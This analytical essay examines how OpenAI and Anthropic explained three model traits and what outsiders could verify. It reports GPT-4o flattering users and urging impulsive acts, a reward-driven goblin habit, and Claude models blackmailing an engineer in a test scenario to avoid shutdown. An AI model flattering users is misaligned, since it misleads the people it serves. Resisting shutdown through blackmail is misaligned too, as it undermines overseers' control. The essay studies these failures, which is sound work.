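### Why GPT-4o started flattering people

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. The company first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

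A second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their feedback probably made the problem worse.

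An invented example shows how a new signal can do this without any change to the old one. OpenAI doesn't say how it combines its signals, so assume a weighted average:

| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Primary only | 60% primary, 40% thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The primary signal still favours the honest answer, but the flattering one now gets the higher total.

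OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive response from users. One of the things it looks at in such trials is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which the update had just added to the reward. A trial that counts approval is poorly suited to catching a model that has learned to seek it. (The last point is an inference.)

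The explanation is plausible, and it fits Ferreira and colleagues' finding that tuning on a reward model's scores can make a model rely more on information it shouldn't use. But OpenAI calls it an "early assessment" and published no data to support it, such as figures for how sycophantic the model was before and after the update, or results from a version trained without the thumbs signal. The post is best read like a medical case report, which describes one patient and suggests a cause that may well be right but hasn't been tested experimentally.

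*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) provides a partial check on OpenAI's account. For this New York Times article, reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that teams at the company concluded they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. This agrees with OpenAI's account, but it probably reflects the same internal investigation, so it isn't independent evidence of the cause.

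Other details in the article fit OpenAI's account less well. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. If so, a signal added in April can't be the whole cause. OpenAI also wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

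### Where the goblins came from

A year later, OpenAI published a more detailed account of a less serious problem. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT.

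The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This narrowed the search for a cause, but it didn't show that training was responsible, because the personality's instructions also called for playful language.

OpenAI then compared the rewards for answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with those words. If the reward had nothing to do with creatures, the figure would be around 50%. But answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage a playful style. OpenAI could have separated the effect of the word from the effect of the style by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the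 answer again, as in the rewriting experiments on reward models, but it doesn't report doing so.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it was less clear why goblins appeared without them. OpenAI found that during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions, and concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. It also describes a feedback loop in which the model writes answers with goblins, some of those answers become training examples, and the next model learns from them. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, along with unusual numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

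This is much better evidence than OpenAI gave for the sycophancy case. It includes measurements of the behaviour, the reward and the training data, and all three support the same explanation. But mentions could also have risen together in both settings because some other part of training encouraged them everywhere. The decisive test would be to train a model without the reward and the affected examples. OpenAI has removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and the model still showed the behaviour. The post gives no results for a model trained after the fix.

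OpenAI offers readers one experiment. It had told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins when working in Codex, its coding tool, and it published a command that removes this instruction. Anyone who ran the command could see whether the model mentioned goblins again, which tests the instruction's effect but doesn't show where the habit came from.

### Why Claude blackmailed people in tests

Anthropic's account of a more serious trait relies on retraining. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for Claude's behaviour:

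- Training meant to make the model helpful and harmless was accidentally rewarding it.
- It was a side effect of other training, such as training for capabilities.
- Safety training hadn't covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction.

They now think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, but in the blackmail scenario it acts on its own.

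Several experiments support this. When the researchers gave the AI in a related scenario a name other than Claude, it misbehaved more often. Like changing Brooks to Nike, this test changes only the name, and the result suggests that the model behaves better when it identifies the character with the one its safety training was about. In another experiment, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, none aimed at the blackmail scenario, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers also added descriptions of tools to some of the harmlessness training, although the tools weren't useful for the task, and scores on tests like the blackmail scenario then improved faster.

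The tools experiment is the most relevant to the cause, because it changes what was supposedly missing. The success of the stories is weaker evidence, because they might reduce blackmail whatever had caused it.

The case against the other two explanations also has a gap. Kutasov and colleagues rule them out partly because reinforcement learning made the models better behaved, even without the new documents. But that run used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness. It is good evidence that those tasks weren't rewarding blackmail, and says little about the capabilities training in the second explanation. (This objection is an inference from the design.)

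Claude's developers say the more direct test, which outsiders can't run on Claude, is part of their usual process. If they suspect that a particular training environment is causing a problem, they train with and without it and compare the results.

### What an outsider would need

Andreou and colleagues needed some money for ads and a few dozen volunteers, and Mousavi and colleagues needed test accounts. Neither group needed Facebook's or TikTok's permission to see inside the system, because each explanation made a claim about something the auditors had done or chosen themselves. A developer's account of training makes claims about things that happened inside the company. For the goblins, the position is roughly this:

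| Claim | What would check it | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| The model mentions goblins more than an older one did | Giving both models the same prompts | The models, for as long as OpenAI offers them |
| The Nerdy reward favours goblins | Scoring pairs of answers that differ only in that word | A summary figure from OpenAI |
| Goblins got into later training data | Searching the data | OpenAI's report of its own search |
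| The reward caused the habit | Training the model with and without the reward | No published result |

Outsiders can therefore confirm that a trait exists but must rely on the developer's account of its cause. They have even less evidence about the cause in the sycophancy case, because OpenAI published no figures about the reward or the data. Methods that estimate the influence of training examples or describe preference data in words wouldn't help, because using them requires access to the data.

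Open models are the exception. Parikh could trace the preference for specialist brands through three training pipelines because their developers had published the stages. But a cause found in an open model may not be the cause in ChatGPT, which was trained differently.

OpenAI's description of its reward signals is the nearest thing in these posts to the disclosure that Article 27 requires of recommenders. It lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. It doesn't give the weights or explain their relative importance, although OpenAI blames the sycophancy on a change in the balance between signals. (The comparison with Article 27 is an inference, since the article covers recommenders on online platforms and not the training of language models.)

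A developer could let outsiders check more without releasing its models or data. For example, it could accept pairs of answers from researchers and return each reward signal's scores for them. Researchers would choose the inputs and know how the two answers differed, much as Andreou and colleagues knew what they had asked Facebook to target. They could find out whether a reward signal gives higher scores for goblins or flattery, but only retraining would show how much that signal contributed to the finished model's behaviour.
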